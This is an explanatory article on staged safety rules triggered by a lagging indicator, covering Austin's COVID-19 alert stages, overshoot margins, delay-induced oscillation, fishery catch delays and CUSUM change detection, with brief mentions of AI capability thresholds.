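# Staged safety responses triggered by one measurement that lags the hazard

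## What is a staged threshold rule, and what does it mean for measurement to lag?

A staged threshold rule is a standing instruction to watch one number and step up safety measures each time it passes a preset value. Cities used such rules to decide on closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, and regulators apply them to banks and to companies that inject fluid underground. The number is usually a proxy for a danger that nobody can observe directly, and it usually lags behind that danger. Officials can therefore follow a rule exactly and still act after the danger has changed.

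Austin, Texas, adopted a rule of this kind in May 2020. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the city moves from its yellow stage to its orange stage when the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions passes 20 a day. Restaurants and bars may serve indoors with some restrictions under yellow, but indoor dining stops under orange. A threshold of 10 admissions separates yellow from a milder blue stage, and a threshold of 120 separates orange from a red stage, in which residents shelter in place. The stages are meant to keep the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care below 331, the number of beds that local hospitals estimated they could provide.

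Every rule of this type has the same parts. The *hazard* is the dangerous quantity, here the infections spreading through the city. The *indicator* is the quantity measured in its place, here hospital admissions. A *stage* is a fixed set of measures that applies while the indicator is within a given range, and a *threshold* is the indicator value at which the rule moves to another stage. The *limit* is the level of harm the rule exists to prevent, which in Austin is intensive care running out of beds. The *operator* is the party whose activity the rule measures and restricts, such as a city, a driller, a bank or an AI developer.

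American nuclear law distinguishes a threshold from a limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* define safety limits for a reactor as bounds on process variables that protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. Where a variable has such a limit, automatic protection must start at a separate threshold, set far enough below the limit for the protection to work before the variable reaches it. The distance between the two is the *margin* (AI developers often say "safety buffer"). It is meant to absorb *overshoot*, which is how far the hazard runs past the threshold before the response takes effect.

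In a reactor, the setting and the limit concern the same variable, so an engineer can compare them directly to find the margin. Austin's thresholds are set in admissions per day, but its limit is set in occupied beds, so the designers needed a simulation of the epidemic to work out how many beds a given rate of admissions would fill. The accuracy of a margin calculated this way depends on the accuracy of the model.

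A rule also has to specify when measures end. A rule with *hysteresis* relaxes a stage at a lower threshold than the one for entering it. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 also has hysteresis, but its higher threshold is the one for switching off, because the problem is cold. The gap stops the boiler from switching on and off repeatedly. Austin's designers used one threshold for both entering and relaxing a stage, and got a similar effect by requiring at least two weeks in each stage.

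### Three delays

The time between a change in the hazard and an effective response to it has three parts, and each has its own causes.

*Measurement lag* is the time between a change in the hazard and its appearance in the reported indicator. A blood test that takes a week to come back shows the state of the blood a week ago. The *review interval* is the time between one reading of the indicator and the next. A gardener who checks the rain barrel every Sunday finds a leak that began on Monday six days late. *Response delay* is the time between someone seeing the crossing and the measures taking effect on the hazard. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *places to intervene in a system*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows describes this delay in the shower of an old London hotel, where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap. The temperature swung between hot and cold because she kept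 adjusting the tap before her last adjustment had taken effect.

If $L$ is the measurement lag, $R$ the review interval and $D$ the response delay, the total delay is

$$L + w + D, \qquad 0 \le w \le R,$$

where $w$ is the wait until the next reading. A crossing that is equally likely to come at any moment waits $R/2$ on average.

For hospital admissions, most of $L$ is the time an infected person spends incubating the disease and then, if it turns severe, ill at home. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) gives a mean incubation period of 4.85 days and a mean time from first symptoms to hospital in Britain of 5.14 days, a total of about ten days. In Singapore, where patients reached hospital sooner, the total was about seven and a half days. A seven-day average adds another three days, because it weights today and the six days before equally and so is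 centred three days ago. On the British figures, an Austin-style reading therefore reflects infections that happened roughly 13 days earlier.

The review interval looks like a clerical detail, but a weekly one adds three and a half days on average, slightly more than the averaging does, and up to a week at worst. Castillo-Laborde, de Wolff and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of event-triggered policies of nonpharmaceutical interventions based on epidemiological indicators*, write it into their general model of threshold-triggered lockdowns. If the authorities last changed the measures on day $t_k$, a Monday, the next change comes on day

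$$t_{k+1} = t_k + t_{\min} + 7\left\lceil \frac{s}{7} \right\rceil.$$

Here $t_{\min}$ is the minimum stay in a stage, in whole weeks, and $s$ is the number of further days until the indicator crosses the threshold. The brackets round up to a whole number of weeks because, in this version, the authorities impose or lift a lockdown only on Mondays. If the indicator crosses on a Tuesday, $s = 1$ and the city waits six more days, until the next Monday.

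Response delay continues after officials issue the order. Pellis and colleagues point out that even if a lockdown ended all transmission in the community, people would still infect others in their households for a while. Officials who want to know whether the order worked also have to wait through the measurement lag again, because the people it saved from infection would not have reached hospital for another ten days.

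Economists have long divided the same delay into two parts. Macmillan's *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes the inside lag, the time between a shock and the policy response, from the outside lag, the time between the policy and its effect on the economy. The inside lag combines delays from slow data, infrequent meetings and slow enactment. The finer division separates these delays because they have different remedies. For example, a faster test doesn't shorten the wait for a committee that meets once a quarter.

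### Lag, noise and bias

Lateness is one of three ways in which an indicator can depart from the hazard. With the hazard $x$ expressed in the indicator's own units, a reading $y$ on day $t$ is, in the simplest case,

$$y(t) = x(t - L) + b + \varepsilon(t).$$

The first term is the hazard's true value on an earlier day, which is how the lag enters the formula. The constant $b$ is *bias*, an error that remains however many readings one takes, like that of a bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too many. The last term is *noise*, an error that varies from reading to reading and averages out to zero, like that of a scale that shows a slightly different weight each time one steps on it. Noise can cause a *false alarm* by pushing a reading over a threshold when the hazard does not warrant it.

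Noise, bias and lag call for different treatment, and fixing one can worsen another. Averaging over a week reduces the noise but lengthens the lag and leaves the bias unchanged. A steady bias does little harm once the designers know of it, because they can move the threshold by the same amount. A drifting bias is harder to deal with. Pellis and colleagues note that if health services miss a constant fraction of infections, the growth rate of recorded cases is still correct, but if they miss a growing fraction, the epidemic appears to grow more slowly than it does.

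Austin chose new hospital admissions as its indicator, a compromise between lag and bias. Yang and colleagues rejected confirmed case counts because their spikes and dips may reflect changes in testing more than changes in the pandemic, so their bias drifts over time. Deaths track transmission more faithfully, but several weeks late. The number of patients in hospital depends on how long each one stays, which shifts as the mix of patients changes. The designers still warned that late, biased or inconsistent hospital reports could trigger false alarms or delay real ones.

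### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers use "lagging" in a related but narrower sense. In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a lagging indicator records an event, such as a leak or near miss, in which a desired safety outcome was not achieved. A leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are carrying out critical tasks, such as inspections, as intended. The guide says that too many companies rely on failure data and so learn of a weakness only after something has gone wrong. It also warns that audits can be too infrequent to catch rapid change, so the review interval can cause lag here too.

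Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on what it is compared with. Hospital admissions lead demand for intensive care, which is why Yang and colleagues call them an early indicator, but they lag infections by about ten days. Austin could use admissions because they rise before intensive care reaches capacity. The closures, however, act on infections, the hazard that admissions lag.

Measuring a hidden hazard through its consequences always involves some lag, because the consequences come later and someone then has to count and report them. Better instruments can shorten the lag but not eliminate it. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* compares two control schemes for the same disease, one using counts from hospital testing, with a delay of 14 days, and the other using rapid public testing, with a delay of two. The only way to avoid the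 lag is to measure causes instead, as a leading indicator does. An overdue valve inspection, for example, comes before the leak, but most overdue inspections lead to no leak, so the extra warning time comes with a weaker connection to the harm.

### Why institutions tie their hands

Instead of following a rule, officials could look at the same lagging measurement and decide afresh each time. The classic argument against this, made in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), applies even when officials are sensible and well informed. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. Once houses are there, its best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then protects them. It does what is best in the circumstances at each step, but ends up worse off than if it had committed to a rule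 beforehand.

Their two-period version shows where the loss comes from. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies in the two periods, $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$ people's decisions, and $S$ the value of the outcome to society. A government that commits to $\pi_2$ in advance chooses it so that

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0.$$

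A government that waits until the second period takes $x_1$ as given and drops the last term, which is the effect of tomorrow's expected policy on what people do today.

*Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) applies the argument to bank supervision. Supervisors may announce that they will close any bank whose capital, the owners' stake, falls below 5 percent of its assets. But when a bank falls below that threshold, supervisors can avoid the cost of winding it up by keeping it open. Bankers who expect such leniency let their capital run down, whereas a rule that forces supervisors to act gives bankers a reason to stay well above the threshold.

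This argument applies only where the operator can anticipate the rule, as bankers can. A virus cannot, though a city's residents can to some extent, so in an epidemic the case for a preset threshold rests more on speed. *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, by the economist Claudia Sahm, makes the same point about recessions. It proposes that payments to households start automatically once the national unemployment rate has risen by half a percentage point, with payments in later years only if the cumulative rise reaches two points. Nobody then has to draft and pass a bill while the recession deepens. *Economic Downturns*, from the US Government Accountability Office, notes that triggers can also end aid. Stopping aid may well be the harder decision to make under pressure.

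Pressure matters at the start too, and when officials set a threshold in advance, nobody yet knows whose restaurant it will close or in which week. A published number is also easy to explain and lets people plan. For example, a restaurant owner who sees the average at 18 can order less food. Austin's leaders worked amid bitter national disputes over reopening, and Yang and colleagues argue that a short, widely acceptable goal (keep the hospitals from overflowing, with as few days of closure as possible) lets policymakers justify each step in terms the public can follow.

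Discretion still has one large advantage, the ability to cope with events nobody foresaw. Buol and Vaughan accept that supervisors who are well funded, insulated from politics and known for keeping their word might handle troubled banks case by case without encouraging other banks to take risks. By that reasoning, a binding rule is most useful to an institution whose promises few people believe.

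### The cost of a single number

In exchange, the institution accepts a rule that responds to only one indicator, even when other evidence plainly shows danger. A refinery where few workers slip or fall, for example, may still be close to an explosion. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, recalls that a main finding of the Baker panel, which reviewed safety at the oil company BP, was that companies should not treat indicators of personal safety as measures of process safety.

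Institutions often guard against this by tracking more indicators than the rule requires. When Austin moved to a lower stage after the Delta wave of 2021, officials considered average admissions along with the share of tests coming back positive, the doubling time of new cases, and the number of patients in intensive care and on ventilators, according to the City of Austin. Extra indicators give officials more information, but they also bring back some of the discretion that the threshold was supposed to remove, since someone has to decide what to do when the indicators conflict.

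Operators who know the threshold have a reason to manage the reported number as well as the danger. One sign of this is *bunching*, where unusually many reported values fall just on the favourable side of a threshold, as when suspiciously many students in a class score exactly the pass mark.

How closely the measurement tracks the hazard varies by field. Hospital triggers such as Austin's respond to admissions, but the infections that matter most are still incubating. Regulators of underground fluid injection use "traffic lights" that slow or stop the pumps when an earthquake exceeds a set magnitude, but the hazard is stress on a fault, which surface instruments can't measure directly. Bank supervisors must step in when a capital ratio falls too low, but the ratio leaves out losses the bank has not yet recognised. AI developers run *capability evaluations*, which test what a model can do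 in a dangerous domain such as biological weapons. They promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a described level of ability that the tests may not reveal.

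## How far does a hazard run past its threshold before action takes effect?

A hazard that is growing when it crosses its threshold keeps growing until the response takes effect. How far past the threshold it gets depends on how fast it grows and on the total delay, $L + w + D$.

Suppose the hazard $x$, in the indicator's units, grows exponentially at rate $g$, as an epidemic does while nearly everyone can still catch the disease. Counting time from the moment it crosses the threshold $\theta$,

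$$x(t) = \theta e^{gt}.$$

The crossing reaches the indicator after $L$ days. Officials see it at the next reading, $w$ days later (at most one review interval $R$), and their measures take effect $D$ days after that. If the measures stop the growth at once, the hazard peaks at

$$x_{\text{peak}} = \theta e^{g(L+w+D)} \le \theta e^{g(L+R+D)}.$$

The right-hand side is the worst case, in which the crossing appears in the data just after someone has taken a reading. To keep even that peak within the limit, designers must choose

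$$\theta \le x_{\text{limit}}\, e^{-g(L+R+D)}.$$

If a hazard doubles every 10 days, the measurement lags it by 12 days, reviews are weekly, and measures take 3 days to put into effect, the worst total delay is 22 days. That is 2.2 doublings, and $2^{2.2}$ is about 4.6, so the threshold must be about 22% of the limit to keep the hazard from exceeding it. The average wait for a review is 3.5 days rather than seven, and with that wait the hazard peaks at 78% of the limit. People looking back may well think the city acted too early, but the same threshold would only just have kept the hazard within the limit if the measurement had crossed it right after a review.

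Shortening any of the delays lets the designers raise the threshold. With daily readings, the worst delay in the example falls to 16 days and the threshold can rise to 33% of the limit. *Using random testing to manage a safe exit from the COVID-19 lockdown* (2020) makes a similar case for testing random samples of the population every day. Officials would see the effect of a policy change much sooner, so a country could reopen at a much higher level of infection and spend less time locked down.

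### A margin fits one growth rate

If the next outbreak doubles every 5 days and the city keeps its threshold at 22% of the limit, the same 22 days contain 4.4 doublings. The hazard then grows 21-fold and peaks at about 4.6 times the limit. Halving the doubling time squares the overshoot factor, so a safe threshold would be below 5% of the limit. An outbreak that doubled every 20 days would peak at 47% of the limit, and the city would close its restaurants earlier than it needed to.

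Growth rates do change this much. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, fitted a simple epidemic model to the first wave in China, Italy, France and Britain. Cases doubled every 2.5 to 3.4 days at first, but every 4.3 to 5.8 days by the time the full lockdowns began to show in the data. Growth slowed partly because of milder restrictions in Italy and Britain, and perhaps because of public fear in France. In Italy, where Casella estimated a measurement lag of nine days, cases would multiply 11-fold during the lag at the faster rate and 3.3-fold at the slower one.

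Officials can lower the threshold when the growth rate rises, but they read the growth rate from the same late indicator. In the worked example, they would learn of the faster spread 12 days after it began, when the hazard had doubled more than twice. To make the margin hold, a designer has to set it for the fastest plausible growth and accept that the rule will usually act too soon.

A hazard that grows by a fixed amount each day is more forgiving. If it rises by $v$ units a day, the worst peak is $\theta + v(L+R+D)$, and the threshold must satisfy

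$$\theta \le x_{\text{limit}} - v(L+R+D).$$

When a hazard grows by a constant amount each day, the threshold belongs a fixed distance below the limit, rather than at a fixed fraction of it as with exponential growth. If water behind a dam rises by 2% of the limit each day, it gains 44% of the limit in the 22 days before action takes effect, so the threshold belongs at 56%. If the water then rises twice as fast, it peaks at 144% of the limit. That may be enough to overtop the dam, but in the exponential example the same doubling of speed took the hazard to 460% of its limit.

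### Hazards that keep growing after action

Both formulas assume that growth stops the moment the measures take effect. Many hazards have momentum, as when the largest earthquake comes after a driller has shut off the pumps. If the hazard still multiplies by a factor $C$ after the response takes effect, the threshold must be lower by the same factor:

$$\theta \le \frac{x_{\text{limit}}}{C\, e^{g(L+R+D)}}.$$

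For linear growth, designers subtract a further fixed amount instead.

Casella's model gives an idea of how large $C$ can be. In it, a government orders a lockdown as soon as reported active cases (people who have tested positive and not yet recovered) reach a trigger level. New infections fall at once, but reported new cases keep rising for the length of the measurement lag. Active cases rise for longer, because patients take about a month to recover and new ones keep joining them. Active cases peaked at 8 times the trigger level on the Italian figures and 10 times on the French ones. The measurement lag alone accounts for a factor of roughly 3.3 in Italy and 4.8 in France, so the remaining factor, $C$, is a little over 2 in each country.

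About 4% of active cases in Italy needed intensive care, so 1,000 intensive-care beds could serve 25,000 active cases. Because cases would still rise eightfold after the government acted, it would have to act at about 3,100 active cases to stay within that capacity. Casella warns that politicians with no training in modelling may overlook this factor until it is too late.

Measures may also slow the growth without reversing it. Casella estimates that after Britain's lockdown the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, was 0.97. Daily cases levelled off instead of falling. With a slightly weaker lockdown, the number would have stayed above one and the epidemic would have kept growing. A hazard that keeps growing will eventually exceed any margin, but a wide margin leaves time to move to the next stage.

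The response delay $D$ can last months. Omelchenko (2026), in *Below-threshold Bistability and Implementation Lag in a Simplex Model*, gives a German example. A law of August 2016, meant to speed up the integration of migrants, set a target wait of six weeks for an integration course. The average wait was 17 weeks in 2016 and rose to 30.5 weeks by 2019.

Omelchenko models support for radical parties but doesn't fit the model to data. In the model, the same policies can produce two stable outcomes, one with almost no radical support and one with a lot. Once support passes the tipping point between them, restoring the policies that used to keep it low may no longer bring it down. An overshoot can be permanent for a hazard of this kind, so designers have to place the limit short of the tipping point.

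### Late corrections and oscillation

A rule that stays in force corrects the hazard again and again, each time on the basis of old readings. The simplest model of this is

$$x'(t) = -k\,x(t-T),$$

where $x$ is now the gap between the hazard and the level officials are aiming for, $T$ is the total delay and $k$ is the strength of the correction. If $k$ is 0.05 per day, officials push the hazard back each day by 5% of the gap as it stood $T$ days earlier.

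Haskovec (2020) explains in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* that the outcome depends only on the product $kT$. When $kT$ is at most $1/e$ (about 0.37), the gap closes smoothly. Between $1/e$ and $\pi/2$ (about 1.57), the hazard swings back and forth past its target, with each swing smaller than the last, until it settles. Above $\pi/2$, the swings keep growing.

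Both limits come from trying a solution of the form $x = e^{\lambda t}$, which works if $\lambda = -k e^{-\lambda T}$. A smooth return needs a real, negative $\lambda$. Writing it as $-s$ gives $kT = sT e^{-sT}$, and the right-hand side never exceeds $1/e$, the value it takes at $sT = 1$. A swing of constant size needs an imaginary $\lambda = i\omega$, which requires

$$\cos \omega T = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \omega = k \sin \omega T.$$

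The first solution is $\omega T = \pi/2$ with $\omega = k$, so $kT = \pi/2$ and one full cycle takes $2\pi/\omega = 4T$. The correction therefore arrives a quarter of a cycle late. It is strongest just as the hazard reaches its target, when no correction is needed, and it pushes the hazard past the target.

The same equation also applies outside public policy. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives these limits for the general equation, and *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) finds the same critical point and the same period of four delays in roots that correct their angle of growth late. With the 22-day delay of the worked example, officials can close up to 1.7% of the gap per day and still get a smooth return. If they try to close more than about 7% a day, they cause swings that keep growing, each lasting roughly three months. Meadows's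 hotel shower works the same way, so the bather does better to turn the tap slowly.

Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2022) derive this equation in *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* from a model of COVID-19 in which the severity of restrictions follows the rate of new infections some days earlier. In their model, $k$ is one divided by the average time a person stays infectious. If that time is 10 days, the control becomes unstable once the delay passes 16 days. This result holds only close to the target, while most people are still susceptible, and if all the information is equally late. If delays vary, with the shortest the most common (an exponential distribution), the model is stable however long the average delay.

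A hazard is even harder to control when it would grow if left alone. Casella estimates that officials can reliably hold a growing epidemic to a planned course only if the total delay is less than about a quarter of the doubling time. If a hazard doubles every 10 days, the delay can be just over two days, but in the worked example it is 22 days. With the fitted delays, such fine adjustment is feasible only for reproduction numbers below about 1.1, and halving the delay would raise this limit only to 1.2. The estimate applies to a standard class of smoothly adjusting controls and allows for some error in the expected effect of each measure. Casella concedes that no theorem rules out a better policy of another kind.

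### Switching on and off

A staged rule switches a whole package of measures on or off, which produces a different pattern from smooth adjustment. Suppose the hazard rises by $a$ units a day without the measures and falls by $b$ units a day with them, and that one threshold $\theta$ governs both switches. Each switch comes one delay $T$ after the hazard crosses $\theta$, as in the systems that *Dynamics of symmetric dynamical systems with delayed switching* (2008) analyses.

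On the way up, the hazard crosses $\theta$ and climbs for another $T$ days, to $\theta + aT$. The measures then take hold and it falls back through $\theta$, but they stay on for a further $T$ days, so it sinks to $\theta - bT$. The full swing is

$$(\theta + aT) - (\theta - bT) = (a+b)T.$$

The size of the swing stays constant for as long as the rule lasts. If the hazard rises by 2 units a day without measures and falls by 1 unit a day with them, a delay of 10 days produces a swing of 30 units. Each cycle has 15 days without measures and 30 days with them. A more effective package, with a larger $b$, shortens the closures but widens the swing.

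If the hazard grows and shrinks exponentially, the same argument applies to its logarithm, so the swing is measured as a ratio. With a 22-day delay, a hazard that doubles every 10 days without measures and halves every 10 days with them rises to 4.6 times the threshold and then falls to 22% of it, which makes its peaks 21 times its troughs.

Hysteresis, a gap $h$ between the thresholds for entering and relaxing a stage, widens the swing to $h + (a+b)T$. In the linear example, setting $h$ at 10 units widens the swing from 30 to 40 units and lengthens the cycle from 45 days to 60, so the city changes stage less often. If the designers create the gap by lowering the threshold for relaxing, the peak stays the same and all the extra swing is on the safe side. The city still spends two-thirds of its time under measures, but in longer stretches.

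A minimum stay in each stage, like Austin's, delays tighter measures if the hazard crosses the next threshold up soon after a change of stage. The hazard then peaks higher, a risk that hysteresis avoids.

*Twenty Hopf-like bifurcations in piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2019) describes limit cycles, which are repeating swings of fixed size, as ubiquitous in on/off control, and shows that either delay or hysteresis can create one. A laboratory rig in *Backlash Identification in Two-Mass Systems by Delayed Relay Feedback* (2018) had both delay and hysteresis. The experimenter set its relay to switch at 0.1 radians per second in either direction, but because of the delay in the control system, it switched at 0.2.

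### Delayed catch limits in simulated fisheries

Fishery managers often know for years that a stock is shrinking before they cut the catch. The limit here is a minimum, because the hazard grows as the number of fish falls towards collapse. Shertzer and Prager (2007), in *Delay in fishery management*, simulated a range of fisheries in which managers cut catches after delays of different lengths. The longer they waited, the deeper the cuts had to be and the more years they had to last before the stock recovered. Prompt action also produced a larger total catch.

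Delay led to collapse most often under two conditions. In the first, each fish reproduces less successfully when the stock is depleted, so the stock recovers slowly. In the second, boats catch young fish, and fish become easier to catch as their numbers fall. Catches per trip then stay high while the stock shrinks, and scientists who don't know that fish have become easier to catch increasingly overestimate how many are left, which adds to the error caused by the delay.

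Brown, Fulton and colleagues (2012), in *How long can fisheries management delay action*, used simulations to measure the effects of delaying catch cuts. The simulated managers followed a rule with two thresholds: they allowed the full catch while the estimated stock was above 50% of the most the sea could support, reduced it steadily below that, and closed the fishery at 20%. They raised the catch as soon as scientists advised it, but lowered it only after the advice to cut had stood for a set number of years, from 0 to 15. The researchers ran each setting 5,000 times, with each run covering 50 years, and counted a stock as collapsed if it fell below 5% of the maximum.

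When the stock's natural growth rate halved over the 50 years, delays of more than five years raised the risk of collapse. Shorter delays barely changed the total catch, but a 15-year delay reduced it by 40% on average. When the growth rate rose by half, a 15-year delay reduced the catch by only 5%. As with the margin formula, the harm from a delay depends on how fast conditions are worsening.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make up for delay by changing the rule. Moving the 20% threshold had little effect. Raising the 50% threshold reduced the risk of collapse, but much less when estimates of the stock were poor. Lowering the maximum catch worked best, perhaps because it slows the decline even before anyone notices that the stock has crossed a threshold. To hold the risk of collapse at 5% while the growth rate fell, managers had to give up less than 5% of the catch if the delay was under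 five years, and about 15% if it was longer. The simulation assumed that boats obeyed each new limit exactly, so managers of real fisheries would probably have to give up more.

Delays of this length are common. Brown and colleagues found a two-year delay for sharks and rays in the North Sea, where scientists assessed the stocks only every second year. Managers of Australian orange roughy took five to seven years to adopt the recommended limits, while scientists and officials debated what catch was sustainable. Several stocks had collapsed by then. On Lake IJssel in the Netherlands, the delay had reached 15 to 25 years by 2008 because the authorities wanted to spare fishers a short-term loss.

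### Delayed punishment in a simulated population

Unlike fish, people and companies can react to the rule. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 240 agents who chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour at each step. Radical behaviour brought the largest reward but carried the highest penalty if punished. An institution averaged the agents' behaviour into an alarm signal, but acted on the signal's value from some steps earlier. The chance of punishment rose steeply once that earlier value passed a threshold. Itkin ran each setting 50 times for 500 steps, and called a run a runaway if the radical share exceeded 40% at any point in its second half.

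The effect of delay depended on the kind of agent. Agents with a fixed habit ignored the alarm and never produced a runaway. Reactive agents, which had no memory and turned radical whenever the alarm was low, were stable in every run without delay. Most of the change came between a delay of 2 steps, where 90% of their runs were stable, and one of 3 steps, where 62% produced a runaway. That share rose to 80% at 4 steps and 96% from 8 steps on. Agents that learned from past rewards and punishments fell in between, with runaways rising from 10% of runs without delay to 66% at 20 steps.

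The mechanism is the late correction described above. Agents turn radical when the alarm is low, the punishment comes after they have stopped, and by the time the alarm falls again they are ready to restart. Itkin shows that a simplified version of the model reduces to the same delay equation, with the same limit of $\pi/2$, and proves that beyond this limit the swings stop growing at a finite size. The runaways in the full simulation were bounded too, since the average radical share in the second half of a run never passed 30%. The exact percentage of runaways depends on the cut-off used to define them. With a delay of 20 steps, the share of runaways among reactive agents is 100% if the cut-off is a radical share of 30%, and 64% if it is 50%.

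Itkin also varied how abruptly the institution responded. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, runaway occurred in 16% of runs under the most gradual response and 64% under the sharpest. A staged rule is at the sharp end of that range because it brings in a whole package of measures at a single value. Splitting the package into several smaller stages would make the response more gradual, but it would also take longer to reach full strength, and a fast-growing hazard would overshoot in that time.

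## How does noise in the measurement change when a rule should fire?

The overshoot formula assumes that the indicator crosses the threshold exactly $L$ days after the hazard does. Noise can make this assumption false, because a reading can pass the threshold while the hazard is still below it, or stay under while the hazard is above. Officials can wait for more readings to confirm the first, but the hazard may grow in the meantime. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of work on detecting changes in a stream of data, describes the same trade-off between a "trigger-happy" rule that raises too many false alarms and an overcautious one that fires long after the change.

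### The price of smoothing

Averaging is the usual way to reduce noise. A seven-day average adds three days to the lag but gives officials a steadier number. If each day's noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the average has variance $\sigma^2/7$, so the typical error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt 7$, or about 2.6. In general, an $n$-day average adds $(n-1)/2$ days of lag and shrinks the error by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Halving the error of a seven-day average therefore takes a 28-day window, which adds 13.5 days of lag.

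Exponential growth changes the lag only slightly. If a hazard doubles every 10 days, its seven-day average is 18% below today's value, equivalent to a lag of 2.9 days.

A seven-day average evens out weekly patterns, such as low counts on Sundays, because every seven-day window contains exactly one Sunday, but averaging does not remove bias.

### Firing early and firing late

Suppose an indicator has daily readings with normally distributed noise, and the hazard has levelled off one standard deviation below the threshold. Each reading then has a 16% chance of exceeding the threshold. A rule that fires on the first such reading has a 70% chance of firing within a week, even though the hazard never crossed the threshold. Weekly readings would increase the average wait for a false alarm from six days to six weeks. Frequent reviews reduce overshoot, but they also cause more false alarms when a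 single reading can trigger the rule.

If the rule requires three readings in a row above the threshold, the same false alarm comes only once in about 300 days, but the rule also fires late. When the hazard is exactly at the threshold, each reading has an even chance of being above it, so getting three in a row takes 14 days on average. Even when the hazard is one standard deviation above the threshold, the rule takes a little over four days on average to fire.

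Designers who know how noisy the readings are can compensate by raising the threshold for a rule that fires on the first high reading, or lowering it for a rule that needs confirmation. If the rule requires three high seven-day averages in a row, the second and third add little confirmation, because consecutive averages share six of their seven readings.

### Adding up the evidence

Factory engineers worked on this problem long before epidemiologists did. In the 1920s and 1930s Walter Shewhart developed control charts, on which an inspector plots each measurement and investigates when one falls outside preset limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection* that judging each measurement alone can delay detection unacceptably when the change is small. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of the evidence instead, a method now called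 CUSUM (cumulative sum).

CUSUM gives each reading $y_n$ a score, the logarithm of how much likelier that reading is after the change than before it:

$$Z_n = \ln\frac{f_1(y_n)}{f_0(y_n)},$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the probability densities of readings before and after. The running total $W_n$ starts at zero and follows

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + Z_n).$$

The procedure adds each new score to a running total, $W_n$, and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. The alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a preset level $a$. Scores are negative on average before the change, so the total keeps falling back to zero, but they are positive on average afterwards, so it climbs. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, which the positive scores after a real change would first have to cancel.

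If the noise is normally distributed and the change raises the mean by $\delta$ standard deviations, the score is $\delta(y_n - \delta/2)$, where $y_n$ is the reading, measured in standard deviations from the old mean. Any reading closer to the new mean than to the old one increases the total.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through 15 simulated readings with a standard deviation of 5. The mean is 50 for the first seven readings and about 56.5 after that. No reading reaches 65, the usual limit of three standard deviations above the mean, so a chart that tests each reading separately never fires. The chapter's cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, set to fire at 5, climbs from 0.1 to 5.9 and fires on the fifth reading after the rise. A rule based on a run of readings above the old mean fires two readings later.

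The chapter also gives the average number of readings before each method raises an alarm. The top row is for false alarms, and the other rows are for real ones.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Single reading beyond three standard deviations | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart gives fewer false alarms than a chart that tests each reading on its own, and still detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast. The single-reading chart is faster only for large shifts, so engineers often run both. Adding more rules to the single-reading chart also speeds up detection, but sharply increases false alarms.

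If a city has just relaxed a stage and isn't sure that was right, its engineers can restart the total at half the alarm level instead of zero. This reduces the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35. False alarms become only slightly more common, rising from one per 465 readings to one per 430.

### The shortest possible delay

The theory of how fast any such method can be began with Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. Lorden judged a method by its average delay in the worst case, taken over every moment at which the change might come and every possible sequence of readings before it. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, he proved that when false alarms are rare, the smallest achievable delay is approximately

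$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I},$$

and that CUSUM achieves it. Here $\gamma$ is the average number of readings between false alarms, and $I$ is the information gained per reading, which is the average score $Z_n$ after the change. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, by Lorden's measure, CUSUM is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that start making things up, explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each reading after the change supplies $I$ units of evidence on average, and the rule must collect $\ln\gamma$ units before firing to keep false alarms down to one in $\gamma$ readings.

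When the mean of a normal distribution shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $I = \delta^2/2$. With one false alarm per 1,000 readings, $\ln \gamma$ is about 6.9. A shift of one standard deviation gives $I = 0.5$ and a delay of about 14 readings, while a shift of two gives $I = 2$ and a delay of about 3.5.

These figures are approximate because the formula leaves out constant terms. The CUSUM in the table detects falls as well as rises. A version that detected only rises would raise about half as many false alarms, roughly one per 930 readings, and would still detect a one-standard-deviation rise in about 10.4 readings. The formula gives a delay of 13.7 readings, about a third too long. The error matters less as false alarms become rarer and the delay grows.

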